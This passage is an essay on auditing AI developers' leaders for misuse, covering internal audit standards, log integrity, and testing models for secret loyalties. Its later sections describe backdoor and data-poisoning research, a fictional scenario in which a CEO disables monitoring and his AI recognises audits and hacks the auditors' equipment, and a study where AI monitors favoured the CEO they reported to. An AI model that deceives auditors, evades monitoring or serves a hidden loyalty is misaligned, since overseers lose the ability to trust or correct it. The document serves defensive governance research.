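These protections are less firm than they sound. The standards call them "essential conditions", but the audit chief can agree with the board and senior management that one is unnecessary, and must then record the reason and any substitute. An audit chief who disagrees can conclude that internal audit doesn't conform to the standards, and should make the written reasons available to an outside assessor, but the standards require an outside assessment only once every five years.

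The audit chief bases the plan on a yearly assessment of the organisation's risks, which must consider senior managers' views. Under the guidance, internal auditors should check the main risks themselves rather than simply trust those views, and should rely on management's information only if they have found that its risk management works. In the ISO/IEC 27001 example, an internal auditor who followed this guidance would not simply accept the chief operating officer's lower score, and would have to give the board a reason for leaving a high-risk area out of the plan.

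The standards also treat managers as a possible threat to the audit itself. Under the standards, managers may impair the audit's independence if they withhold records, try to narrow an approved scope, or press auditors to change findings. The audit chief must report such incidents to the board. These rules are more specific than SOC 2's criterion that the board be independent of management.

The standards list a possible threat to independence when internal audit examines an activity run by the senior executive to whom the audit chief reports for everyday administration, but only if that executive is "non-CEO." Without this exception, an audit chief who reported to the chief executive could audit nothing, because the chief executive is responsible for every activity. The standards describe reporting administratively to the chief executive as a leading practice, since it gives the audit chief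 status and access. But the board only provides "input" on the audit chief's performance review and pay, so a chief executive who can't single-handedly dismiss the audit chief may still have a large say in the audit chief's bonus.

### After a leader accepts the risk

Suppose an internal auditor finds that the chief operating officer's searches of a customer database have gone unlogged since March, and that the chief executive signed a statement accepting the risk. At the Social Security Administration, a similar signature from Moghaddassi settled the matter. Under the internal audit standards, the audit chief would still have to consider whether management has accepted more risk than the organisation tolerates. If so, the audit chief raises it with senior management and, if they don't resolve it, takes it to the board. The guidance recommends recording who accepted the risk.

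The rule on accepted risks is the most useful one in the standards for catching an order to bypass a control, because it applies even when all the paperwork is correct. However, it requires the audit chief to discuss the problem with senior management first, which gives the chief executive time to turn any disabled logging back on and prepare an explanation. The audit chief need not tell management about private conversations with the board concerning an executive's impropriety, but that exception doesn't remove the requirement to discuss the accepted risk with senior management.

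The other weakness is that the process ends with the board. Under the standards, the audit chief isn't responsible for resolving the risk. Before sending final results outside the organisation, the audit chief must take advice from lawyers or senior management as required, unless a law provides otherwise. If the directors side with the chief executive, the searches remain unlogged even though the audit chief has fully followed the standards.

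### Schuett's proposal

*Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) was among the first to recommend internal audit to AI companies. It mainly argues that internal audit gives the board a source of information besides executives. Most directors work part-time and depend on executives, who may tell them what they want to hear. If the executive in charge of risk reports that the risks are under control, the audit chief can explain how far to trust that report.

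Schuett cites OpenAI as a cautionary example. In November 2023, its board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, reportedly because directors felt he had withheld information and even lied to them. Schuett adds that these reports should be treated with caution and that it is hard to tell what internal audit would have changed. Another reason to doubt its effect is that the directors already had the formal power to dismiss Altman and used it, yet he was back within days. Better evidence from an internal auditor could have helped them and might have won over some employees and investors, but it would not have increased their authority.

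Internal auditors at a developer could attend meetings, interview staff and review documents to check whether the company follows its own safety framework or only ticks boxes. They could also commission an outside red team and take reports from whistleblowers, including infrastructure engineers, whom California's whistleblowing law might not cover. Schuett notes that taking such reports isn't a typical role for internal audit. It seems to be common now, though, as the Internal Audit Foundation's *2026 North American Pulse of Internal Audit* (2026) lists ethics and whistleblower programmes among audit chiefs' most frequent extra responsibilities.

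Schuett concedes that senior managers often find informal ways to influence internal audit, and that few people understand both auditing and frontier AI. He therefore recommends outside auditors as well, and expects regulation to be necessary eventually.

### Four choices for an AI developer

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) breaks the idea into four practical choices. The table's last column applies each choice to an executive's order to bypass a control.

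| Choice | Options | Effect on finding an executive's order |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Models, the systems around them, or governance | System records show that a control was off; a governance audit asks who decided it |
| Sourcing | Own staff, an internal audit chief with outside specialists, or an outside firm | Outsiders depend less on the executive for their careers, but may not know whom to ask |
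| Frequency | Yearly, half-yearly or quarterly, ad hoc, or continuous | Only continuous checks are likely to catch a control that is off for one weekend |
| Access | Structural, procedural, operational or technical information | Interviews and logs are the most useful; organisation charts are the least |

Gomez and colleagues list "override controls" among the governance risks to audit, along with board oversight, safety committees, release gates and escalation. The phrase most naturally refers to the rules on who may overrule a safety decision. This resembles what financial auditors call management override, though Gomez and colleagues do not presume that risk in every audit.

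Governance audits are the cheapest of the three because they rely mainly on interviews and documents, but they can miss what the technology is doing. The paper's example is the credit agency Equifax, which had risk registers and incident policies in 2017 but left known vulnerabilities unpatched. To investigate an executive's order, the auditor would need both the logs, which would show a gap on Saturday, and interviews, which might show who asked for it.

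The paper's illustrative risk register shows how internal audit could still overlook internal misuse. Theft of model weights by a state scores 15, while internal misuse of an unreleased model scores 8, and risk-based auditing directs effort to the highest scores. The three audits in the sample plan cover tests of a model's cyber capabilities, the filters that block harmful outputs, and incident response. The paper builds these examples around outside misuse and doesn't offer them as a recommended plan. Even so, a real developer with similar scores might take years to audit internal misuse.

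The paper favours an in-house head of internal audit who can bring in outside specialists. The company could then restrict its most sensitive material to its own auditors. It could also change the arrangement later, as the British bank Monzo did when it moved from a fully outsourced function in 2018 to a largely in-house one by 2024. A company that uses only its own staff may seem to be checking its own work, while an outside audit firm that also sells the company consultancy has a conflict of interest.

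Companies usually audit high-risk areas once a year. Rapid reviews of a new problem take six to eight weeks, and continuous auditing uses software to check controls all the time. Someone has to watch the software, and that person should not be an executive whose account it checks.

AI developers have the best reason to depart from the ordinary standards when deciding what auditors can access. Unrestricted access to model weights would create another way to steal them, so Gomez and colleagues suggest supervised "clean rooms", time limits and different levels of access. These precautions are sensible, but they also give management a credible reason to refuse unwelcome requests. An auditor investigating the unlogged searches needs configuration records and interviews with administrators, not the weights. But if executives decide what counts as too sensitive, they could withhold those records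 as well. It helps to follow Gomez and colleagues' rule that auditors who can't get technical evidence should offer only limited assurance and explain how the restriction affects their conclusions.

### The EU code's commitment

According to Gomez and colleagues, Commitment 8 of the EU's code of practice requires each signatory to define, allocate and document responsibility for assessing whether its processes for managing severe risks are adequate. The results go to the management body or an equivalent, such as the board.

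The code doesn't prescribe who does the assessing. A summary by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, lists five levels at which developers allocate responsibility, from the supervisory body down to the operational teams and then assurance providers. It includes internal and outside auditors only "if available". A developer without an internal audit function can therefore sign the code, but it must still give its board the assurance some other way. If it asked the head of security to do this, the board would be relying on someone who reports to the chief executive to assess controls that the chief executive can overrule.

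### Pressure to change findings

For *The Politics of Internal Auditing* (2015), Patricia Miller and Larry Rittenberg surveyed 494 chief audit executives in North America, a sample size given by the Journal of Accountancy. The main results appear in Accounting Today's *Corporate Pressure Threatens Objectivity of Internal Auditors*:

- 54.7% said that somebody had directed them at least once to omit or modify an important finding.
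- 49.0% had received directions not to do audit work in high-risk areas.
- 31.5% had received directions to work in low-risk areas so that an executive could investigate or retaliate against another person.

The last figure is a reason to be careful about giving internal audit more power. A leader who can direct the auditors could have them go through the expenses of an engineer who refused an order.

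"At least once" can cover a long career. If every respondent had been an audit chief for ten years, with the same independent risk each year, a yearly risk of about 8% would produce the 54.7%. Some of the pressure may also have had fairly ordinary motives, since Miller's definition includes leaders who manipulate an audit "to protect an organization" as well as those who want a personal benefit. An audit chief who receives such an instruction may also refuse it.

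A larger survey the same year found less pressure. Rittenberg's *Ethics and Pressure* reports on 14,518 internal auditors in 166 countries. About 23% said that someone had directed them to suppress or significantly modify a finding they believed to be valid, and another 11% preferred not to answer, so the true share among respondents could be as high as 34%. Only about a quarter of the respondents were audit chiefs, which may explain much of the difference from the North American survey, since an executive who wants a finding changed will probably speak to the person in charge. Rittenberg adds that auditors who resisted sometimes suffered pay cuts, unwanted transfers or dismissal.

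Both surveys are more than ten years old. The Internal Audit Foundation's survey of 373 audit chiefs in late 2025 has newer evidence on a less overt form of pressure, limited funding. Thirty per cent said their funding was insufficient, up from 22% a year earlier, and 19% reported a budget cut, up from 11%. Companies cut budgets for many reasons, so these figures don't show that executives were punishing auditors.

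In the same survey, 59% of audit functions that considered themselves fully or almost fully aligned with the organisation's strategy had sufficient funding, compared with 29% of those only somewhat aligned. This may be because well-run companies both plan their audits carefully and fund them. But an audit chief could also conclude that auditing what executives care about helps secure funding, and few executives want their own access examined.

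### Founders, chairs and budgets

If a founder controls enough votes to replace the directors, the audit chief's protections largely disappear, because all of them depend on the board. The founder can't dismiss the audit chief directly but can install directors who will. The standards require the audit chief to document any governance structure that limits independence, but this doesn't change who holds the votes. Where no board or similar body exists, the standards allow "board" to mean the head of the organization, so a founder in that position could authorize the audit chief's dismissal.

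A voting rule protects Facebook's privacy committee from Zuckerberg. Giving an audit committee the same protection would make its oversight of the audit chief much more effective, though few founders would adopt such a rule voluntarily.

A chief executive who chairs the board is a less serious problem. They can influence the agenda and may receive the audit chief's papers before the other directors do. But the standards allow an audit committee to act as the board, so the audit chief can report to independent directors and meet them without the chief executive. This works as long as the chief executive doesn't choose the committee's members.

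Management can also weaken internal audit by cutting its budget, without forbidding any particular audit. The three audits in Gomez and colleagues' sample plan take 100, 100 and 80 days, or 280 in total. A 25% cut leaves 210 days, enough for the first two audits but not the third. If the third were a review of executives' access, there would not be enough staff time to do it. According to the Internal Audit Foundation, audit chiefs at listed and privately held companies mostly report administratively to the chief financial officer, who is well placed to propose such a cut.

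The board has to approve the budget, and the audit chief must explain how any shortage affects the plan. The guidance also suggests listing the next audits that more money would have paid for. An independent board that read this list would see the missing review and could restore the funds, so a chief executive who doesn't also control the directors would find it much harder to block a review by cutting the budget.

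### What the leading developers have disclosed

In the 2024 version of the article, Schuett wrote that none of the frontier developers seemed to have an internal audit function. Schuett based this on public information and acknowledged that companies might have kept such structures private or given them other names. In December 2025, Gomez and colleagues still found little evidence that internal or external assurance covered developers' governance as a whole or their compliance with their own safety frameworks.

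The position is less clear for developers that belong to larger companies. Gomez and colleagues describe internal audit as standard at listed firms, and both Meta and Google DeepMind's parent, Alphabet, are listed. Their corporate auditors could presumably examine the AI laboratories too, though they might spend most of their time on financial controls.

Other teams do some of the work of internal audit. Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing Team tries to show how the company's plans for controlling its models could fail. Anthropic also had METR review its internal analysis of the risk that a model might sabotage its work. Both give the company a second opinion about its models, but neither replaces an auditor who can question an executive and take the answer to the board.

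Each developer that signed the safety chapter of the EU code should already have decided who provides the assurance to the board, and could publish the answer without helping an attacker. The internal audit standards require a charter to state whom the audit chief reports to. A developer that published its charter would also let outsiders see whether the chief executive can bypass the audit chief.

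## What an audit standard for misuse by AI company leaders would need

An auditor can report that a leader misused an AI system only if the standard defines misuse. Misuse is harder to define for a chief executive than for an engineer, because an engineer who copies model weights without permission has plainly broken a rule, but a chief executive can usually authorize the copying.

### When a leader's use of AI counts as misuse

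A workable definition would ask which rule the leader broke, whatever the leader's rank or motive. Leadership misuse would then mean that a leader uses or changes an AI system, weakens the controls on it, or orders somebody else to do so, in breach of at least one of the following:

- the law
- a commitment that the company has published
- an internal rule that the leader cannot change alone

The law covers the most obvious cases, such as using a model to break into a rival's network. But Forethought points out that some actions that would help a coup, such as training a secret loyalty into a model, may not be illegal.

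Published commitments fill part of that gap. If a developer tells customers that its staff read conversations only to investigate abuse, a chief executive who browses them out of curiosity breaches the commitment, even with a valid login. The wording in force on that day applies, so the company can't undo the breach by editing its website afterwards. But a company chooses what to promise, and a cautious lawyer might advise it to promise very little.

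Internal rules can be more precise. Suppose the board requires two people to approve any copying of the model weights, and only the board can change this rule. A chief executive who tells one engineer to make a copy alone has broken it. If the chief executive could change the rule by email, the order itself would change the rule. Moghaddassi's signature at the Social Security Administration broke no rule of this kind.

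The standard would have to set some minimum rules itself and require developers to adopt them in a form that no leader can change alone. Otherwise, a founder with the power to change every rule could avoid a violation by changing the rule first.

This definition leaves out decisions that are merely reckless or unpopular, such as releasing a model too early or openly giving a chatbot a political slant, because security auditors have no special competence to judge them. Unlike COSO's definition of management override, it includes breaches in good faith, such as a chief executive ordering staff to switch off monitoring to end an outage. An auditor can establish that somebody broke a two-person rule far more easily than they can establish why, so the auditor should report the breach and let a board or regulator judge the motive.

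### What existing proposals offer

Forethought wants developers' security to be "robust against senior executives" and suggests several measures. Staff could use models without guardrails only through an interface that logs their use, or with several people's permission, and a developer could avoid training such models at all. Different teams would write the description of how a model should behave, turn it into training data, and train the model, so that nobody controlled every stage. Several people would review the code. Right after training, the developer would store a digital fingerprint of the weights (a short code that changes if anyone alters the file) in several places. A red team would then try to gain access to a model without guardrails or insert a secret loyalty.

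An auditor could check all of these measures, though Forethought addresses them to developers and governments and does not define what counts as passing. The fingerprint reveals changes made after training, but it would miss a loyalty that somebody trained into the model, because the fingerprinted file would already contain it.

Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, explain why executives are harder to restrain than other insiders. Senior leaders can often override security controls, present unusual access as a business need, and influence internal reviews. Auditors normally rely on those controls, access checks, and reviews. However, the paper's four main recommendations to the US government, which include voluntary security guidance and government-led red teaming, don't single out executives. Banerjee and Aarne also warn that junior researchers with direct access to training systems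 pose a risk and attract less attention. A standard aimed at leaders should therefore add to ordinary insider controls, not replace them.

Brundage and colleagues address how thorough an audit should be by defining four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. Their cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Length | Rough cost | What it could still miss |
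|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | Any intentional concealment |
| AAL-2 | Months | $1 million or more | Long-running concealment and undisclosed training runs |
| AAL-3 | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Methods of evasion unknown to the designers |

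Only the top two levels are meant to catch a company that deliberately deceives its auditors. At AAL-1, auditors largely believe what the company tells them. At AAL-2, they gather direct evidence but assume that nobody is deceiving them. At AAL-3, they could examine any system or decision, read internal messages about safety and security, and review safety exceptions as the company grants them. That would give them a fair chance of noticing an executive's order. But Brundage and colleagues recommend only AAL-1 for frontier developers in general, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. In January 2026, they thought AAL-3 might be feasible by early 2027 if significant investment began soon.

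Their risk categories don't mention leaders either. They want audits to cover intentional misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, information security, and social harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots. They define misuse as the work of "malicious actors", with examples such as cyberattacks and fraud. A chief executive could be a malicious actor, and the information security category includes theft by insiders. An auditor could therefore investigate leaders under this scheme, but could also complete the audit without considering them.

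Brundage and colleagues mostly treat the company as the possible deceiver, but in a case of leadership misuse, the chief executive may also be deceiving the board and most of the staff. Searching for undisclosed training runs would help against both kinds of deception. But sending the full report to "relevant executives", as Brundage and colleagues recommend, could warn the person responsible.

### Eight requirements

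The table combines these proposals with practices from other fields. "Inference" in the last column means that none of the regimes examined so far has the requirement in this form, so its value is untested.

| Requirement | Test | Evidence | Ground for failure | Established elsewhere? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company names its leaders as a possible threat | Look for each leader's access and authority in the threat assessment | Risk register, with the author of each score | It omits a leader, or a leader scored the risk they pose | Yes. Financial auditors presume management override |
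| People outside management fix the scope, which includes internal models | Compare the scope with records of computing use | Lists of models, clusters and accounts | The company left one out without the outsiders' consent | Partly. Bank supervisors set their own scope; Brundage and colleagues propose covering internal models |
| No leader accepts a risk from their own access or orders | Trace each acceptance and exception to whoever benefits | Signed forms and the emails behind them | The beneficiary signed, or someone the beneficiary can dismiss | Inference. NIST's optional joint authorization with an outside organisation comes closest |
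| Auditors check all privileged changes against a log copy that leaders cannot alter | Match the two logs and question staff about sensitive changes | Both logs and private interviews | Nobody can explain a gap or mismatch | Partly. Journal-entry testing looks for override; the outside copy is an inference |
| Staff face an order-to-bypass exercise approved outside management | A real executive gives a scripted improper order | The script, and a record of who complied, refused or reported | Management avoided the exercise or chose the script | Inference. European authorities approve plans for other simulated attacks on banks |
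| Staff can safely refuse an improper order and report it | Send a test report and follow up past refusals | Reports, and records of pay and dismissals | The accused controlled the report, or the company punished a refusal | Partly. California requires a reporting channel; a written right to refuse is an inference |
| Specialists examine models for secret loyalties | Inspect data, code and weights, and test how models treat named leaders | Training records and fingerprints | The company refuses access or can't trace its training data | Inference, from proposals and early experiments |
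| People outside management hire and pay the auditor and receive the full report | Follow the contract, the money and the report | Contract, payments and proof of delivery | A leader can dismiss the auditor or hold back the report | Yes, in the Gujarat experiment and in bank supervision |

Most of the grounds for failure concern whether the company let the checks work. A company could pass even if its chief executive gave an improper order, as long as an engineer refused, the report reached an independent director, and the director acted on it. If any improper order meant failure, everyone at the company would have a reason to hide it. For the same reason, a company shouldn't fail the first time its staff obey an improper order in an exercise, but the auditor could fail it if the next exercise showed no improvement.

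Brundage and colleagues recommend that if a company withholds evidence without adequate justification, auditors draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors may. Under this standard, a developer that withheld the chief executive's access records for August would fail that month's log check.

### Checking 12,000 changes

Suppose a developer's staff make 12,000 privileged changes in a year, and three of them carry out improper orders from a leader. An auditor who picks 25 changes at random has about a 0.6% chance of including at least one of the three (roughly 3 × 25 ÷ 12,000). Picking 60 raises the chance to about 1.5%. The auditor would need to pick about 2,500 changes for a 50% chance and about 7,600 for a 95% chance.

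Small samples work well for finding common faults. If a tenth of changes lacked approval, a sample of 25 would include at least one unapproved change about 93% of the time. Improper orders from leaders are probably much rarer, and an auditor who picked one might not recognise it.

Software can compare all 12,000 changes with the outside log copy. If it sets aside 11,600 as routine, that leaves 400 that weakened monitoring or logging, opened access to weights, gave a leader new permissions, or had no matching request. An auditor then asks the person who made each of these changes who wanted it and why. At half an hour per change, the interviews take 200 hours, or about five weeks for one auditor.

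If all three improper changes are among the 400, the auditor will talk to everyone who carried out the orders. If three different engineers made them and each independently has a 50% chance of telling the truth, the chance that at least one does is about 88%. If each has only a 10% chance, it falls to 27%. These probabilities are invented, but they show that protecting employees matters as much as the software, because once the auditor checks every change, the result depends mainly on whether frightened people will tell the truth.

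A copy of the logs has to leave the company's control as events happen. Each server could send its entries to an outside holder, along with a short signal every minute even when nothing has changed. If somebody switched off logging for a 60-hour weekend, the holder would miss 3,600 signals from each server, and the first missing signals would raise an alarm. The holder could phone an independent director that night, while people still remembered who had asked for what.

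Even a complete check of changes would miss orders that don't require a change, such as a chief executive telling an analyst to ignore an alert or asking an engineer who already has access to run a query. It would also miss an order with a convincing business reason if the software classified it as routine, and anything done on a machine that never sent logs. The auditor could find some of those machines by comparing the log sources with the developer's chip purchases and electricity bills.

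### Looking for secret loyalties

An auditor could use logs and interviews to look for an order to bypass controls. If the order's purpose was to train a secret loyalty into a model, the auditor would also need to examine the model. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a 2026 paper, includes executives at AI companies among the possible beneficiaries of such loyalties. It argues that defenders have something specific to look for, because a secret loyalty serves a particular person or organisation.

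The best experimental evidence so far suggests that auditors who can only ask a model questions will struggle to detect a secret loyalty. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) tested small open models that secretly favoured one politician in certain circumstances. When the auditor didn't know whom the model favoured, the detection rate was 0% for all five kinds of prompt tested. When the auditor knew the name and asked directly, between 10% and 17% of answers from the three main models revealed the loyalty. Each figure is rough because it is based on only 30 answers.

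This gives a standard another reason to name leaders. Auditors required to test for loyalty to the chief executive, the founders and the largest investors would start with a list of names. They should also test how the model treats comparable people at other companies, because a model might flatter any famous executive. Lamerton and Roger made a similar comparison. When the auditor also knew when the loyalty appeared, one model showed the behaviour in 18% of answers for the politician it was loyal to and 4% to 8% for four others. But a list of names would not help if the leader had chosen an unexpected beneficiary, such as a newly created company.

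Inspecting the training data worked better. An AI reviewer picked out planted examples even when they made up a small share of the data, although it became less precise as the share fell. The Foundation for American Innovation describes another experiment in which auditors found a hidden goal only when they had the model's weights and training data. A team that could only query the model did not find it, and most outside auditors have no more access than that. Forethought would also give auditors the training code and the history of changes to it.

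Auditors who check only a sample of the training data could easily miss tampering here too. According to Banerjee and Aarne, researchers found that 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off) in models of several sizes. If those 250 were among 10 million documents, a random sample of 1,000 would include at least one only about 2.5% of the time. Auditors would therefore need software that scans every document. Even that may not be enough, because Banerjee and Aarne also describe an attack whose planted examples got past an AI reviewer that had been told exactly how the attack worked.

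No auditor can yet certify that a model has no secret loyalty. An honest report would state that the auditor found none and describe the access and tests behind that finding. A company therefore fails the requirement if it refuses access or can't account for its training data, both of which an auditor can establish.

### A chief executive who quietly gains full access

A fictional scenario by the AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 forecast, is a useful test of the eight requirements. In 2027 the chief executive of a leading developer, "OpenBrain", fears that the government will take control of the company, so he decides to make its AI systems secretly loyal to himself. The scenario assumes that developers can reliably give AI systems the goals they want, that others can't easily check those goals, and that one company is well ahead. The group's members put the probability of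 a chief executive becoming dictator through AI at between 2% and 20%, assuming that AI systems don't take over on their own.

At the start, the chief executive already uses an internal model that refuses no requests and keeps no log. Under the eight requirements, this model would have been in scope, and he could not have accepted the risk of the missing log himself. He would have needed an outsider to sign off on that risk, or he would have had to hide the model. If he hid it, a comparison with records of computing use might have exposed it.

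He then spends about a month collecting administrative permissions. Each would appear among the sensitive changes, because any new permission for a leader is listed there. To get the rest, he tells a few submissive employees on the security and alignment teams that he is secretly investigating insider threats. This is a very good cover story because the company has recently discovered Chinese spies, and it explains both the unusual access and why nobody should mention it.

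A real investigation might need this secrecy. The developer could require that an independent director be told about every confidential investigation and confirm that it is real to any employee asked to help. Employees could then check the claim without alerting a spy. An order-to-bypass exercise could use the same scenario, so that staff practise contacting the director.

Once the permissions are in place, several monitors and logging systems are turned off while copies of the AI retrain OpenBrain's models. The outside log holder would notice the missing signals within minutes. The chief executive conceives the plan in July and carries it out in August, so an audit at the end of the year would come months too late. Somebody has to watch the log copy every day.

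The standard offers less protection once the plan has succeeded. In the story, rival executives later insist that their own AI systems audit OpenBrain's. By then OpenBrain's newest system can recognise the tests and hack the auditors' equipment, and the results come back clean. Under the eight requirements, a clean result would not cancel a failure elsewhere, so the company would still fail because nobody could explain the gap in August. The auditor could then insist that it return to a model from before the gap.

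The requirements might still not have stopped him. The director who took the employee's call could have been his ally, or the AI might have broken into the outside log as well. The AI Futures Project also describes a subtler method. The chief executive edits the internal document that sets out how the AI should behave so that conflicts are resolved in his favour, and the public sees only a summary that omits this. An auditor would have to compare the summary with the internal document. If the company had never promised that its summary was complete, the edit might count as misuse only if the standard's own minimum rules prohibited it.

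The proposed remedies include early transparency and tamper-proof oversight of all employees at such companies. Another is that no single person or AI should understand the whole monitoring system, which an auditing firm could follow by giving different parts to different teams. The employees' submissiveness was written into the story, so it can't show how real employees would behave, but it does show how little time there might be to respond.

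### Objections

Cost is the easiest objection to answer for the largest developers. A $5 million annual audit would cost a company with $10 billion in annual revenue 0.05% of that revenue. Delays to research are a more serious objection. Forethought warns that safeguards that slow people down are harder to introduce and easier for a leader to justify removing. Two-person approval should therefore cover only the changes that matter most. If 600 of the 12,000 changes affect weights, logs or monitoring, and a second person spends ten minutes on each, the reviews take 100 hours a year.

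In an emergency, even ten minutes may be too long. If an attacker is inside the network at 3 a.m., the engineer on duty has to be able to act alone. Most emergencies require closing access, whereas a leader who wants to misuse a system usually needs to open it. The standard could therefore let one person tighten a control at any time but require two to loosen it. Some emergencies would still require loosening a control quickly, such as when a faulty monitor crashes the whole service. One person could then use break-glass access that expires after a few hours and automatically notifies the outside log holder.

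The outside holder of the log copy could store only a fingerprint of each entry, which would address the objection developers will also raise, that the copy could reveal their secrets. The fingerprints would show whether anybody had later changed the original entries, and the auditor could read those on the company's premises. Brundage and colleagues hope that cryptographic methods will eventually let a company prove facts about its systems without revealing anything else, but these methods still need too much computing power for practical use at scale. Detailed logs also create legal risk for the company because a court could order it to hand them over, though that same possibility might deter a leader from misuse.

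Collusion is harder to prevent. For the most sensitive changes, one of the two approvers should be someone the chief executive can't dismiss. Forethought also recommends that separate human teams keep control of different stages of development even if AI could do all the work, so a leader would still need human accomplices.

An AI system that monitors staff may also favour its boss. So and Imas (2026), in *Loyalty Capture*, asked eight AI models whether a fictional company should cut an investment. Cutting it could help the chief executive earn a $250,000 bonus. The researchers told each model that it reported to the chief executive, the board or an outside audit firm. Models that reported to the chief executive recommended cutting 8.1 percentage points more of the budget when the company was about to miss the bonus target than when it was on course to reach it. For models that reported to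 the audit firm, the increase was 4.3 points.

The gap of 3.8 points is small and statistically weak (p = 0.065 on a one-sided test), and three of the eight models showed no significant tendency to help the chief executive. The models are also old now, and the experiment concerned a bonus, not security. But a developer can easily tell its monitoring AI that it reports to an independent director, and the auditor can check both the instruction and who receives the alerts.

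The hardest problem is a leader who controls the board, because they can amend the internal rules, replace the directors who receive reports, and cancel the audit. A contract with someone outside the company would help. Forethought notes that a leader can't unilaterally change the terms on which a government buys AI, so a government could make the audit a condition of purchase. Forethought also wants information about AI projects to reach both officials and legislators from all major parties, which would make it harder for a president and a chief executive to suppress a bad report together.

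Certificates could also lapse automatically when the conditions behind them no longer hold, as Brundage and colleagues propose. If one condition was that independent directors receive the auditor's reports, a founder who removed those directors would lose the certificate, and customers would see the loss. A founder willing to lose the certificate and the government contracts could still go ahead, unless a law required the audit and a regulator was prepared to enforce it.
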